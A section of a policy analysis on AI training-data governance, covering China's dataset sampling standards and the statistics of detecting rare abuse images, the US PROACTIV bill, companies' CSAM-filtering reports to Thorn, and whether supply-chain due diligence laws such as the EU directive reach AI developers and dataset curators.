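xAI's own disclosure also names only broad groups of sources, so it is hard to see a trade secret in it. The company has a better argument about what the state might demand next, since AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but lists its topics as a minimum. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A clear limit would help both sides, because a developer can currently comply by publishing very little, and the state has no definite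 standard for judging that inadequate.

### China's limits on bad data

China has set numerical limits. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It succeeds the technical document TC260-003. Both apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated both.

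A company must assess each source before collecting from it and check the data again afterwards. It may not collect from a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English text of the draft national standard. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the final version kept the 5% limit.

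TC260-003 also requires two tests of the training data as a whole. In the first, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. In the second, software checks a random 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. According to AGORA's text of the document, an item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. CSET notes that some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are familiar outside China, while other parts of the document concern China's political system and history. Every failed item counts equally toward the pass rate, whether it is an abuse image or a politically unacceptable paragraph.

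The company can run these tests itself or hire someone to do so, and it submits the results when it registers its service with the authorities. "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but a company that needs the authorities' approval has an obvious reason to follow it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models.

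A companion standard on pre-training data may be more useful for tracing illegal content. Under it, companies should label every item of data with its source, record the addresses of the pages they collect and keep contracts with their suppliers, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A developer that did this could tell a hotline where it had found an abuse image, which Amazon at first failed to do. Companies should also use a list of at least 10,000 keywords to identify risky data, which would work on text and captions but not on uncaptioned pictures.

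### What a sample of 4,000 can find

If a share p of the items in a dataset is bad, a random sample of n items contains np bad ones on average. The chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images among LAION-5B's 5.85 billion links, so p is about 0.00000055. A sample of 4,000 links would contain 0.002 of them on average, so about 450 teams would each need to draw a separate sample to expect one suspected image among them. The table applies the same calculation to other problems that researchers and curators have found in image datasets.

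| Problem | Share of the dataset | Average number in a sample of 4,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces that CommonPool's blurring missed | At least 0.78% | 31 | Almost certain |
| Sexual pictures in LAION's hand-labelled sample | 0.35% | 14 | Almost certain |
| Harmful images of minors in NudeNet | 0.1% | 4 | 98% |
| Résumés in CommonPool | 11 per million | 0.04 | 4% |
| Suspected abuse images in LAION-5B | 0.55 per million | 0.002 | 0.2% |

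Sampling is therefore good at finding common problems, such as pornography, racist abuse and unblurred faces, and a sample of 4,000 items is large enough for the Chinese limits. A dataset in which 5% of items are bad would fail the 96% test more than 99 times in 100, while one with 3% would nearly always pass. Checking each source can also identify a website devoted to illegal material. If one page in 20 on a site is illegal, checking 60 random pages gives a 95% chance of finding at least one illegal page.

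A few days' work by people who could lawfully look at the pictures in NudeNet would probably have revealed the problem six years earlier. The dataset could still have passed the Chinese test, because four bad pictures in 4,000 leave a pass rate of 99.9%. A percentage limit does not suit material that is illegal in any quantity. The abuse images in LAION-5B would have to be about 90,000 times as common as Thiel's count suggests to put the dataset over the 5% limit on their own.

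To have a 95% chance of finding one abuse image in LAION-5B, a reviewer would need to check a random sample of about 5.4 million pictures, which would take more than seven years at ten seconds each. Even if the sample came only from the 3% of entries that LAION had scored as most likely to be unsafe, 4,000 pictures would contain an average of just 0.07 abuse images. Software that checked a random 10% of the dataset would cover about 320 of the suspected images and miss the other 2,900. To find rare illegal images, someone has to run every file through hash matching or a classifier, and deal with the false flags.

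### The PROACTIV bill

Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* on July 22, 2025. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting child sexual abuse material in datasets that crawlers or scrapers have collected for training AI. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it does not appear to have become law. It will lapse if not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

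The framework would be for AI developers and "data collectors", whom the bill defines as people who specialise in collecting, cleaning, labelling and organising large amounts of data for training AI. LAION would probably fit this definition, but Common Crawl could reasonably argue that it doesn't, because it collects pages for anyone's use. The bill does not mention hosts.

Including curators makes sense because developers rely on what curators say about their data. In *Compliance Rating Scheme*, Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri (2025) point out that users of a public dataset have no practical way to verify its makers' claims about their sources. They propose rating datasets on criteria such as whether the makers have published their collection and filtering methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

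Developers and data collectors who followed the framework would get a safe harbour. Nobody could bring a "cause of action" against them for detecting, removing or reporting CSAM unless they had acted with malice, recklessness or gross negligence, or had committed other serious misconduct. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) says this would ensure that companies acting in good faith "aren't legally punished for accidentally handling CSAM". The bill's text may not achieve that, because a cause of action normally means a civil claim, and the main danger for a curator who finds abuse images is a criminal charge of possessing them. Few people seem likely to sue a company for deleting CSAM, so the protection does little unless it also binds prosecutors.

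The sponsors fairly cited Thiel's audit in support of the bill. They also cited nearly half a million reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, but most of these were false positives from Amazon.

### What companies reported to Thorn

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human persuaded leading AI companies to sign a set of child-safety principles and report on their progress. The signatories agreed to avoid training data from sources with a known risk of CSAM, to detect and remove any CSAM in their data, and to report confirmed cases. They also promised to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on both pictures of children and adult sexual content.

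Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected the results for the year to April 2025. Companies could answer Thorn's survey, supply a link to a report they had already published, or do both. The accounts of training data differ so much that it is difficult to compare them:

- Google described hash matching and classifiers at several stages, and said it had found "a number of instances" of CSAM in 2025 and reported them.
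- Meta said it filters every dataset except those that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms with standard protections against CSAM.
- Anthropic, a year after the commitments began, was still setting up hash matching. It had started to use a general filter for sexual content on crawled images. Its models did not generate images.
- Mistral, a French developer, removes all nudity with its own classifiers and excludes certain domains. It would not disclose how well the classifiers perform.
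- OpenAI offered one general statement, that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data.
- Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, trains only on footage from its clients. The studios guarantee in their contracts that it contains nothing illegal, and Metaphysic's staff review every item anyway.

Civitai and Invoke reported that they had no training data to clean because they do not develop models. That is reasonable for Invoke, which sells image-generation software. Civitai distributes models that other people have trained, but the commitment on training data does not require it to find out what data they used.

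Metaphysic and Mistral both reported that they had audited 100% of their datasets for CSAM. Metaphysic meant that a person had looked at everything, whereas Mistral was referring to its nudity filter. Portnoff and Simpson warn in a footnote that such a filter may not recognise some characteristics of CSAM, and that some sexualised pictures of children contain no nudity. Anthropic's filter is also a general one, so it may miss CSAM too. In its own review of the year, Thorn concluded that companies need tools built specifically for CSAM.

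Meta's exemption for platforms is also questionable. Meta judges a platform partly by whether its terms prohibit CSAM and whether it publicly claims to screen for it with standard tools. Reddit would presumably qualify, as might many other large services, but some of the confirmed images in LAION-5B were on Reddit. A company with Meta's resources could hash-check files from such platforms too, at little extra cost.

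Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn has not "independently confirmed, investigated or audited" the companies' information. For companies that agreed, Thorn compared what they said they had done with what they had promised. It found no gap on training data at Metaphysic, Civitai or Invoke, though the last two had no data to check. It published no such comparison for Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic.

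## How supply-chain due diligence law works

A phone maker may be six companies away from the mine that supplied one of its metals. If an armed group controls the mine, each company in between can say that another was better placed to notice, much as LAION, its hosts and the developers who used its list could. Since 2010, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have passed several laws that make this excuse harder to use in minerals, clothing and other trades. Many of these laws borrow from non-binding guidance by the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

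### Causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies of every size. What a company should do about a harm depends on its part in it:

- A company may cause the harm itself. A mine owner who employs children should stop, and make amends to them.
- It may contribute to a harm that someone else does. A clothing brand that doubles an order without extending the deadline may contribute to forced overtime at the factory. The brand should stop doing this, repair its share of the harm and press the factory to deal with the rest.
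- It may be directly linked to the harm through a supplier, however distant, without having caused or contributed to it. A phone maker whose metal came from the mine should press for change. But as Debevoise and Enodo (2017), a law firm and a consultancy, point out, the principles do not expect it to provide a remedy.

Under the principles, a company has "leverage" when it can change a wrongdoer's behaviour. A company with too little leverage should try to increase it, for instance by joining other buyers or offering the supplier training. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing what would happen to the people affected, since miners who lose their only buyer may end up worse off. John Ruggie (2016), who wrote the principles, insisted that leaving must be an option, particularly when severe abuse continues without progress. A company that stays because it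 has no other source should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse.

The boundary between contributing to an abuse and being linked to it is unclear. The principles count omissions as conduct, so a company that has known of an abuse for years and done nothing may have begun to contribute to it, but they do not specify when. Under the principles, companies should also not assume that due diligence will fully protect them from liability, although it should help them defend a claim.

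### Following tantalum through the OECD's six steps

The OECD has produced much of the practical guidance on due diligence, as the Teaching Business and Human Rights Handbook's *Human Rights Due Diligence* notes. Its 2018 general guidance has six steps, and its guide for minerals is more detailed. The supply chain for tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors that store charge in a phone, shows how the steps work. Much of the ore comes from Congo and Rwanda, where people often dig it by hand. Traders and exporters sell it to a smelter, which sells the metal to a capacitor maker, which supplies the factory that assembles the phone.

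1. The phone maker adopts a policy on minerals from conflict areas, puts a senior manager in charge and writes the policy into its contracts.
2. It looks for harm. It cannot trace thousands of parts at once, so it starts where severe abuse is most likely. It asks the assembler who made the capacitors, and the capacitor maker which smelters supplied the tantalum. Then it reads the smelters' audits.
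3. It acts on what it finds. Suppose an audit reveals that a smelter buys from a trader who pays an armed group. The minerals guide calls for buyers to suspend or end such purchases immediately, so the phone maker tells its capacitor suppliers to avoid the smelter until it drops the trader. For lesser problems, such as bribery, they can keep buying while the supplier improves.
4. It checks later whether the smelter really dropped the trader.
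5. It publishes the names of its smelters, the problems it found and what it did about them.
6. It helps to repair any harm that it caused or contributed to.

Smelters are so important because only a few dozen of them process the ore from a great many small mines into metal for thousands of manufacturers. Smelting also mixes ore from different mines, so nobody can tell from the metal where it came from. The smelter is the last company that can compare a sack of ore with its papers. A stage where most of a supply passes through a few firms is a control point, and checks are cheapest there. The OECD's guide therefore recommends independent audits of smelters, whose results manufacturers can share. These audits are still reliable only if the papers are genuine.

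A single phone maker has little leverage over a smelter because it buys only a small share of the smelter's tantalum, and buys it indirectly. But the smelter would lose most of its market if hundreds of manufacturers refused to use its tantalum. Buyers therefore usually have to act together to make a smelter an effective control point.

### Passing duties on by contract

The phone maker has a contract with its assembler, but probably none with the smelter. It can require the assembler to put certain terms into its contracts with suppliers, and to make those suppliers do the same, until the terms reach the smelter. If a company along the way leaves the terms out, they don't reach the suppliers beyond it.

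Some of these clauses make a supplier guarantee that its goods contain no metal from a conflict mine, and pay if the guarantee proves false. They settle who bears the loss, as Common Crawl's indemnity clause does, but a supplier may sign without checking anything because it would otherwise lose the order. Clauses that make the supplier name its smelters, let auditors in and report problems are more useful because they produce information.

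Contracts pass the law's requirements on to companies it doesn't cover. Hellewell (2026), in *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, expects many employers outside the scope of the EU's rules to encounter them anyway in customers' contracts, supplier codes and tender conditions. Small suppliers complain about this, with some reason, since each customer may send a different questionnaire about the same factory.

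### Disclosure, conduct and exclusion

The Guiding Principles advise governments to consider "a smart mix of measures", some mandatory and some voluntary. Most mandatory measures are laws that require companies to disclose what they do about abuses, require them to take certain steps, or keep goods linked to abuses off the market.

| Law | Design | Who it covers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 1502 (US, 2010) | Disclosure | Companies that file reports with the US securities regulator and need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for their products | Liability for missing or misleading filings |
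| Modern Slavery Act, section 54 (UK, 2015) | Disclosure | Companies doing business in the UK with turnover of at least £36 million | Court order to publish a statement |
| Duty of vigilance law (France, 2017) | Conduct | Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | Court orders, with payments until the company complies; damages |
| Conflict minerals regulation (EU, 2017) | Conduct | Importers of the same four minerals and metals, above set volumes | Left to each country |
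| Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (Germany, 2021) | Conduct | Companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | Fines of up to €8 million, or 2% of turnover for the largest companies; exclusion from public contracts |
| Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (EU, 2024, amended 2026) | Conduct | Companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover; foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; damages only where national law allows |
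| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (US, 2021) | Exclusion | Anyone importing goods into the US | Refusal of entry |
| Forced labour regulation (EU, 2024) | Exclusion | Anyone selling products in the EU or exporting them from it | Withdrawal and disposal of the product |

### Laws that require disclosure

Section 1502 requires a company whose products need one of the four minerals to first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the mineral came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country. If the company has reason to think it did, it must investigate the source and publish a report. The company may keep buying from a mine that finances a militia, provided it discloses this.

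The rules also originally required companies to state publicly when they had not found a product to be "DRC conflict free". A federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that this requirement violated the First Amendment. xAI now makes a similar argument against California's AB 2013. In 2017 the regulator's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that reported only their inquiry into the country of origin and left out the investigation.

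The British law requires less. A company must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery and trafficking out of its business and supply chains. If it has taken none, it can comply by saying so. Both laws rely on customers, investors or campaigners to read the documents and react.

### Laws that require action

France left enforcement to the courts. Large companies must publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Unions, campaign groups and others with an interest can give a company three months' notice and then ask a court to order compliance. In the first full judgment, in December 2023, a Paris court told the postal company La Poste to improve its plan after a union sued. Victims can also claim damages, but they must prove that a better plan would have prevented their injury, which is difficult when several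 other companies separate them from the defendant in the supply chain. The law would also have allowed fines of up to €10 million, but France's Constitutional Council struck down the fines because the duties were worded too vaguely to justify punishing companies for breaching them.

Germany appointed a regulator instead, the export control office BAFA. A company must analyse the risks in its own business and at its direct suppliers every year, act on what it finds and run a complaints procedure. For suppliers further away, it must act only once it has substantiated knowledge of a possible abuse. A phone maker must assess its assembler every year, but need not look into a mine further up the chain until someone, perhaps a journalist, brings it evidence. The Act gives victims no new right to damages, although they can still sue under other laws.

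The EU's conflict minerals regulation has bound importers since 2021 and puts the duty close to the control point. It covers companies that import ore or metal, but not phone makers that import finished components. Importers above the volume thresholds must follow the OECD's minerals guide, which includes identifying smelters and relying on independent audits. The regulation covers much the same subject as section 1502, but it requires checks as well as a report and applies to conflict areas anywhere in the world. It doesn't ban any minerals. *Simplified, not abandoned*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes the regulation as a complement to the broader due diligence directive.

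### The EU directive after the 2026 amendment

The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In 2026, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* raised them to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, which may remove 70% of the companies from the directive's scope, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I*. Member states have until July 26, 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must comply from July 26, 2029.

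The amendment also changed how companies look for harm. They begin with a scoping exercise using only reasonably available information, which generally means not questioning suppliers. They then examine the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. A phone maker could identify tantalum as a risk from public reports alone, and then investigate its smelters. If a smelter had fewer than 5,000 employees, the phone maker could ask it only for information the company could not reasonably get elsewhere, for example from an industry audit scheme. Authorities will not penalise a company for missing a harm if it followed the process properly, or for dealing with the worst harms first.

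If everything else fails and the abuse is severe, the company should suspend the relationship and keep working with the supplier on a solution. The 2024 text would have required the company to end the relationship as a last resort. If the suspension lasts until the supplier deals with the abuse, the change probably matters less than it seems to, because a suspended supplier isn't paid either.

The loss of the EU-wide civil liability rule matters more. The 2024 text let victims claim full compensation from a company that harmed them by intentionally or negligently failing to carry out due diligence. Each country now decides whether to allow such claims, and must ensure full compensation only where its law holds a company liable. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026) describes businesses as liable "at a national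 level", which makes liability sound more certain than it is.

A more technical deletion could also hurt victims abroad. European courts normally apply the law of the country where an injury happened. The 2024 text would have required them to apply European liability rules instead, but each EU country may now choose whether to do this. If a Congolese miner sues a phone maker in Europe, Congolese law could therefore govern the claim.

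Member states have less freedom to add requirements of their own. They may not impose stricter general rules on how companies identify, prioritise and address harm. They may still require due diligence for specific products, services or situations, but not for a whole sector.

### For and against the narrowing

The amending directive relies on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The directive argues that the very largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers, the greatest impact on human rights and the most resources for checks. It also aims to spare smaller companies from excessive questions.

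Campaigners object most to what victims lost when the EU dropped its common liability rule. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Overview of key Omnibus I developments relating to the CSDDD* argues that the rule had strengthened the right to a remedy and given businesses more clarity. The point about clarity is a fair answer to the complaint about burdens, since a company operating across Europe may now face a different liability rule in each country.

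A company's size is also a poor guide to whether it can stop a harm. A smelter with 300 employees may know far more about its ore than a phone maker with 100,000. Under the Guiding Principles, both should carry out due diligence, and size affects only how elaborate it should be. The directive may still affect the smelter through the phone maker's contracts, but the amendment discourages the questions that make such contracts useful. The effect will depend on how strictly authorities interpret the rule that companies may ask only for necessary information.

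### Germany's Act, in force but barely enforced

The German government wants to weaken its Act before the EU rules replace it. Its October 2025 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), would abolish the duty to publish an annual report, retroactively to January 2023, but keep the other duties. The government expects this to save 5,200 companies a total of about €4.1 million a year, or roughly €800 each.

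Cutting the reporting requirement saves companies little and loses considerable information. In a statement on the draft bill, the German Institute for Human Rights (2025) called reporting a core element of due diligence because it lets the authority see what companies do. In the Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg*, 17 trade associations also consider the saving trivial, but they complain that the costly duties remain and call for the suspension of the whole Act.

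The bill would also abolish nine of the 13 offences, according to WPK, Germany's chamber of auditors. Companies could still be fined for failing to prevent or remedy human rights abuses, to plan how to end a supplier's abuses, or to set up a complaints procedure, but no longer for failing to analyse their risks. Under the Act, the duty to take preventive measures begins when a company's analysis finds a risk, so a company that never did the analysis might avoid a fine altogether, a flaw similar to one in American law on abuse images.

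The Bundestag has debated the bill but not passed it. Without waiting for it to pass, the economics ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only serious violations, and that November BAFA switched off the online form for reports, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, an investigation by the public broadcaster ZDFheute, found in August 2026 that BAFA's supply-chain department had filled 83 of its 101 planned posts, and that only 38 of those employees were working on supply-chain checks.

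In July 2026 the governing parties agreed to adopt the EU's rules without additions, which would exempt nearly every company the German Act now covers. In a legal opinion for a campaign coalition, Grabosch (2026) estimated that about 95% would be exempt, leaving roughly 250 covered. The headline of an article by van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*, gives the remaining number as 150. Grabosch notes there is no official count.

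Grabosch also argues that legislators may lower existing human rights protections only under strict conditions. The 2024 directive states that it is not a reason to reduce existing protection under national law. But a recital to the 2026 amendment adds that countries may still adjust their existing due diligence laws to match the directive, "in particular their scope". Recitals do not override a directive's articles, but this one makes Grabosch's argument considerably harder to defend. Koch (2026) reports in *Lieferkettengesetz* that the government was still working on the change in December 2026, when the charities Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam asked it to add a right to damages instead.

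### Laws that exclude goods from the market

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act reverses the burden of proof. US customs officers presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, or by a company on a government list. The law sets no minimum share, so officers can stop a shirt sewn in Vietnam because some of its cotton grew in Xinjiang. The importer can trace the cotton to farms elsewhere, or provide clear and convincing evidence that nobody was forced to work. Independent inspectors cannot work freely in Xinjiang, so tracing is the only realistic option, and an importer gains nothing by not knowing where its cotton came from.

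The EU's forced labour regulation will apply from December 14, 2027, to products made anywhere, including in the EU. Authorities must establish, rather than presume, that forced labour was used at some stage of production, though they can rely on the available facts if a company refuses to cooperate. They can then order the company to withdraw the product from sale and dispose of it. If forced labour was used to make a replaceable part, the disposal order covers only that part.

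The regulation does not require companies to carry out due diligence. But before opening a full investigation, authorities must consider what a company has done to prevent forced labour, so even a small company has a reason to check its suppliers and keep records of the checks.

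## Whether due diligence law reaches training data

Legislators wrote none of these laws with AI training data in mind, but some are broad enough to cover it. In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (*Stanford Technology Law Review*, 2025), Johnston works out which of them apply to AI companies. Johnston concentrates on harm to workers, health and the environment, such as the distress of low-paid Kenyans who read violent text for OpenAI. Johnston describes the filtering of harmful data as a step in building a model, but doesn't consider whether the data itself might violate someone's rights. The analysis is still the place to start, because a law can require AI companies to check their data only if it applies to them.

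### Which laws apply to AI companies

Developers mostly sell access to a model as a service, so laws that cover only goods do not apply to those sales. The table gives Johnston's conclusions as of 2025, when the EU directive still had its original thresholds.

| Law | Covers services? | Google and Microsoft | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | Yes | In scope | Possibly in scope already, and likely to be soon |
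| Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act | Yes | In scope | Out of scope: too few employees in Germany |
| Norway's Transparency Act | Yes | In scope | Out of scope: no fixed place of business in Norway |
| California Transparency in Supply Chains Act | No | In scope for their devices, but not for AI | Out of scope |
| US bans on imports made with forced labour | No | Only for goods they import | Only for goods they import |

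The Norwegian law, in force since 2022, has the lowest thresholds. It covers companies that meet two of three conditions: revenue above 70 million kroner, a balance sheet above 35 million kroner, and an average of 50 full-time employees. Anyone may write to a covered company and ask for information about its due diligence. A Norwegian could therefore at least ask Google how it keeps private photographs out of its training data.

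California's law requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about slavery in their "direct supply chain for tangible goods offered for sale". California already had hundreds of companies selling online services when it passed the law in 2010, so Johnston reasonably infers that legislators left services out on purpose.

A developer outside a law's scope may still face questions as a supplier to a company inside it. The insurer Allianz gives its staff a customised version of ChatGPT, and Volkswagen has built ChatGPT into its cars. The German Act covers the steps "necessary" to provide a product or service, and Johnston thinks Allianz's tool would probably qualify because Allianz credits it with large gains in productivity. That seems doubtful, since Allianz could sell insurance without it. Volkswagen is a better example because the chatbot is part of the car. Even so,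 Volkswagen would have to examine the sources of OpenAI's data only once it had substantiated knowledge of a possible abuse. A public audit like Thiel's could provide that knowledge, but only if OpenAI had disclosed that it used the audited dataset.

Companies vary widely in what they publish about their suppliers. In 2025 Johnston found that Microsoft and Google published annual supply-chain reports, and that Microsoft compared its practices with the German and Norwegian laws and three countries' modern slavery acts. OpenAI had a code of conduct for suppliers, but didn't define who counted as a supplier, explain how it checked compliance or say how many problems it had dealt with. Johnston found no such code at Anthropic. Johnston describes OpenAI and Anthropic as falling short of their "pending" duties under the EU directive, which is a little harsh, since those duties don't begin until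 2029 and companies need to report only on financial years starting in 2030 or later.

Johnston finds four main gaps in the law:

- The United States has no general due diligence law.
- Thresholds and tests of physical presence exclude important AI companies elsewhere.
- Existing laws barely deal with harm from the use of a model, such as discriminatory hiring.
- It is often unclear which company must report on a stage that several share. If OpenAI rents a data centre from Microsoft, for example, either could leave the chips to the other.

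The last gap would be worse for a dataset that hundreds of developers share. To address the thresholds, Johnston suggests a country could apply its law to any foreign company with $10 million in revenue or 100,000 users there. This would work for companies like OpenAI, which can serve a whole country without having an office there. It would work less well for a volunteer group that earns nothing from its dataset and may not know how many people use it.

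### The EU's higher threshold

Johnston tested foreign developers against the original threshold of €450 million in EU turnover, which the amended *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) raises to €1.5 billion.

Google and Microsoft remain far above the new threshold. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in its 2025 filing. OpenAI's position is less certain because it doesn't publish its revenue by region. Projections put its worldwide revenue for 2025 at more than $11 billion. If a euro is worth $1.15, about 5% of that would have had to come from the EU under the old threshold, and about 16% under the new one.

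OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both be in scope when the duties begin in July 2029. The directive counts a foreign company's turnover in the financial year before last, and the company must meet the threshold two years running, so the decisive years appear to be 2026 and 2027 rather than 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $5.5 billion to $10 billion in the first half of 2025. Anthropic projected in early 2025 that its revenue might reach as much as $34.5 billion in 2027, in which case it would meet the threshold for that year if 5% of that revenue came from the EU.

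For an EU developer to be covered, it must also have more than 5,000 employees. The French developer Mistral could match OpenAI's European revenue and remain exempt with 4,000 staff. The directive has a lower turnover threshold for companies that earn large royalties from franchising or licensing, but it applies only if the agreements impose a common identity and uniform business methods, which an ordinary licence to use a model doesn't do.

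The higher threshold matters most for smaller developers. Stability AI, Runway and Hugging Face are almost certainly far below €1.5 billion. If the LAION-5B affair happened again in 2030, the directive would probably impose no duties on any of them.

### Non-profits outside the directive

Common Crawl and LAION are much too small for the directive to cover. They would probably be exempt at any size, because the directive applies only to certain legal forms. In Germany these are kinds of company and partnership, but LAION is a registered association. Foreign organisations are covered only if they have a comparable form, which Common Crawl, as a Californian charity, probably doesn't have.

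The EU may reconsider both limits. By July 2031 the European Commission must report on whether the directive should cover other legal forms, return to its original thresholds, and have separate rules for high-risk sectors. If the EU included non-profits without lowering the thresholds, the directive would still not cover LAION or Common Crawl.

In other industries, large customers pass their due diligence duties on to small suppliers by contract. But Common Crawl and LAION give their data away, so developers cannot press them to accept such terms by threatening to stop buying.

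### Websites and curators without contracts

A company must examine its own operations and those of its "business partners", which the directive divides into direct and indirect. A direct partner has a "commercial agreement" with the company that relates to the company's operations, products or services. An indirect partner has no such agreement but "performs business operations related to" those operations, products or services. Either can be any "entity", so a non-profit could qualify even though it has no duties of its own under the directive.

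A newspaper that sells its archive to a developer is clearly a direct partner. Stability AI helped to fund LAION-5B, so LAION might have been its direct partner, depending on the terms of that funding. Common Crawl is harder to classify. The indemnity clause in its terms of use is a kind of agreement, but nobody pays for the data, so a court might not consider the agreement commercial.

Common Crawl could still be an indirect partner. The directive's definition of the supply chain includes "sourcing" and the "supply of raw materials", which describes Common Crawl's role fairly well, and Common Crawl hosts a training dataset for Nvidia. But "business operations" suggests a trade, and Common Crawl collects pages for anyone who wants them. The case for treating a curator like LAION as an indirect partner is stronger, because LAION assembled its list specifically for training models.

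A newspaper whose site a developer scrapes without permission is probably not a partner, since it publishes for its readers and may be trying to keep the developer's crawler out. The person who uploaded a picture to the site is even less likely to qualify. Oddly, this means a developer must consider how a website operates if it pays for the pages, but probably not if it takes them without asking.

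This matters less than it seems to, however, because crawling, downloading and training are the developer's own operations, and it must look for harm arising from them whether or not it has any business partners. If a developer downloads an abuse image from a link in LAION's list, having no contract with LAION doesn't excuse it, because it made the copy itself. The definition of a partner still determines whether the developer must also try to change how the curator works.

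The directive's main tools for that task, contractual promises and suspension, are designed for commercial relationships. The curator of a free dataset loses no revenue when a company suspends its use. Large companies have other leverage over non-profits. For example, Amazon stores Common Crawl's archive for free and could make better removal procedures a condition of that support.

Where a partner is small, the directive may require the larger company to help it with training, better systems or even money. If the company asks a small partner for contractual promises, it must also pay for any independent check that those promises are kept. If courts accept LAION or Common Crawl as a business partner, a large developer might therefore have to help pay for screening the data it uses. That would be sensible, since the developer has the money and the curator can clean the dataset for everyone,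 but it depends on a generous reading of the definition of "business partner", which nobody has yet tested.

### When the data itself is the harm

Due diligence laws mainly deal with harm done during production. A shirt sewn by a forced labourer causes no further harm when a shop stocks it, but each copy of an abuse image or a leaked medical record can again harm the person it shows or describes.

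The directive's wording is broad enough to cover both situations. It defines an adverse human rights impact as an "impact on persons" that results from the abuse of a right listed in its annex, and doesn't limit this to impacts from making an input. How well the annex fits depends on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Closest right in the annex | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM | A child's protection from "all forms of sexual exploitation and sexual abuse"; privacy | Good |
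| Intimate images shared without consent | Privacy, honour and reputation | Good |
| Personal data | Privacy | Good if the use is arbitrary or unlawful |
| Pirated works | None listed | Weak |
| Lawful but harmful material | Usually none | Poor |

For CSAM, the annex relies on Articles 34 and 35 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 34 covers the exploitative use of children in pornographic materials. A developer could argue that this refers to whoever made the pictures, and that an unnoticed copy on a server exploits nobody. A separate protocol to the convention expressly covers distributing and possessing such material, but the annex doesn't list it. The right to privacy avoids this problem, because copying a picture of someone's abuse harms their privacy regardless of who made the picture. The annex also prohibits using children to produce pornography, but as a form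 of child labour, which fits the original offender much better than a developer.

Authors whose books a developer has pirated would have to rely on the directive's provision for unlisted rights. The provision applies if the right appears in one of the human rights treaties named in the annex, a company is capable of abusing the right, the abuse directly impairs an interest the treaty protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. One of those treaties, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, protects authors' moral and material interests in their work. Authors could try this argument, but they would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

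Racist abuse and bad medical advice in training data are hard to fit under the annex. It prohibits unequal treatment only in employment, and a hateful page in a dataset of billions of pages doesn't directly impair any particular reader's rights, because any harm would come later, when a model repeats it.

Many of those later harms fall outside the directive, which, after the sale, covers only partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A developer might still be responsible when a model on its own servers reveals someone's medical record, because the developer runs the service. It would probably not have to examine what other people do with its open-weight model on their own computers, although filtering the training data gives the least protection there.

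Where the directive applies, it could require more checking than American criminal law, under which someone who hasn't noticed an abuse image commits no offence. Companies must act on harms they "should have" identified as well as those they did. They must take measures that are effective and "reasonably available", and address the most severe and most likely harms first. Abuse images are rare in web data, but the harm is severe, and large developers can obtain lists of hashes of known images. A large developer that never checked its images against such a list would find that hard to defend. Companies must also keep records of their checks for at least five years.

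The directive is less clear about what a developer must do if it finds abuse images after training. The developer should end or minimise the harm, in proportion to how severe the harm is and how much the developer contributed to it. It must delete the files, but the directive doesn't settle whether it must also retrain the model at enormous expense.

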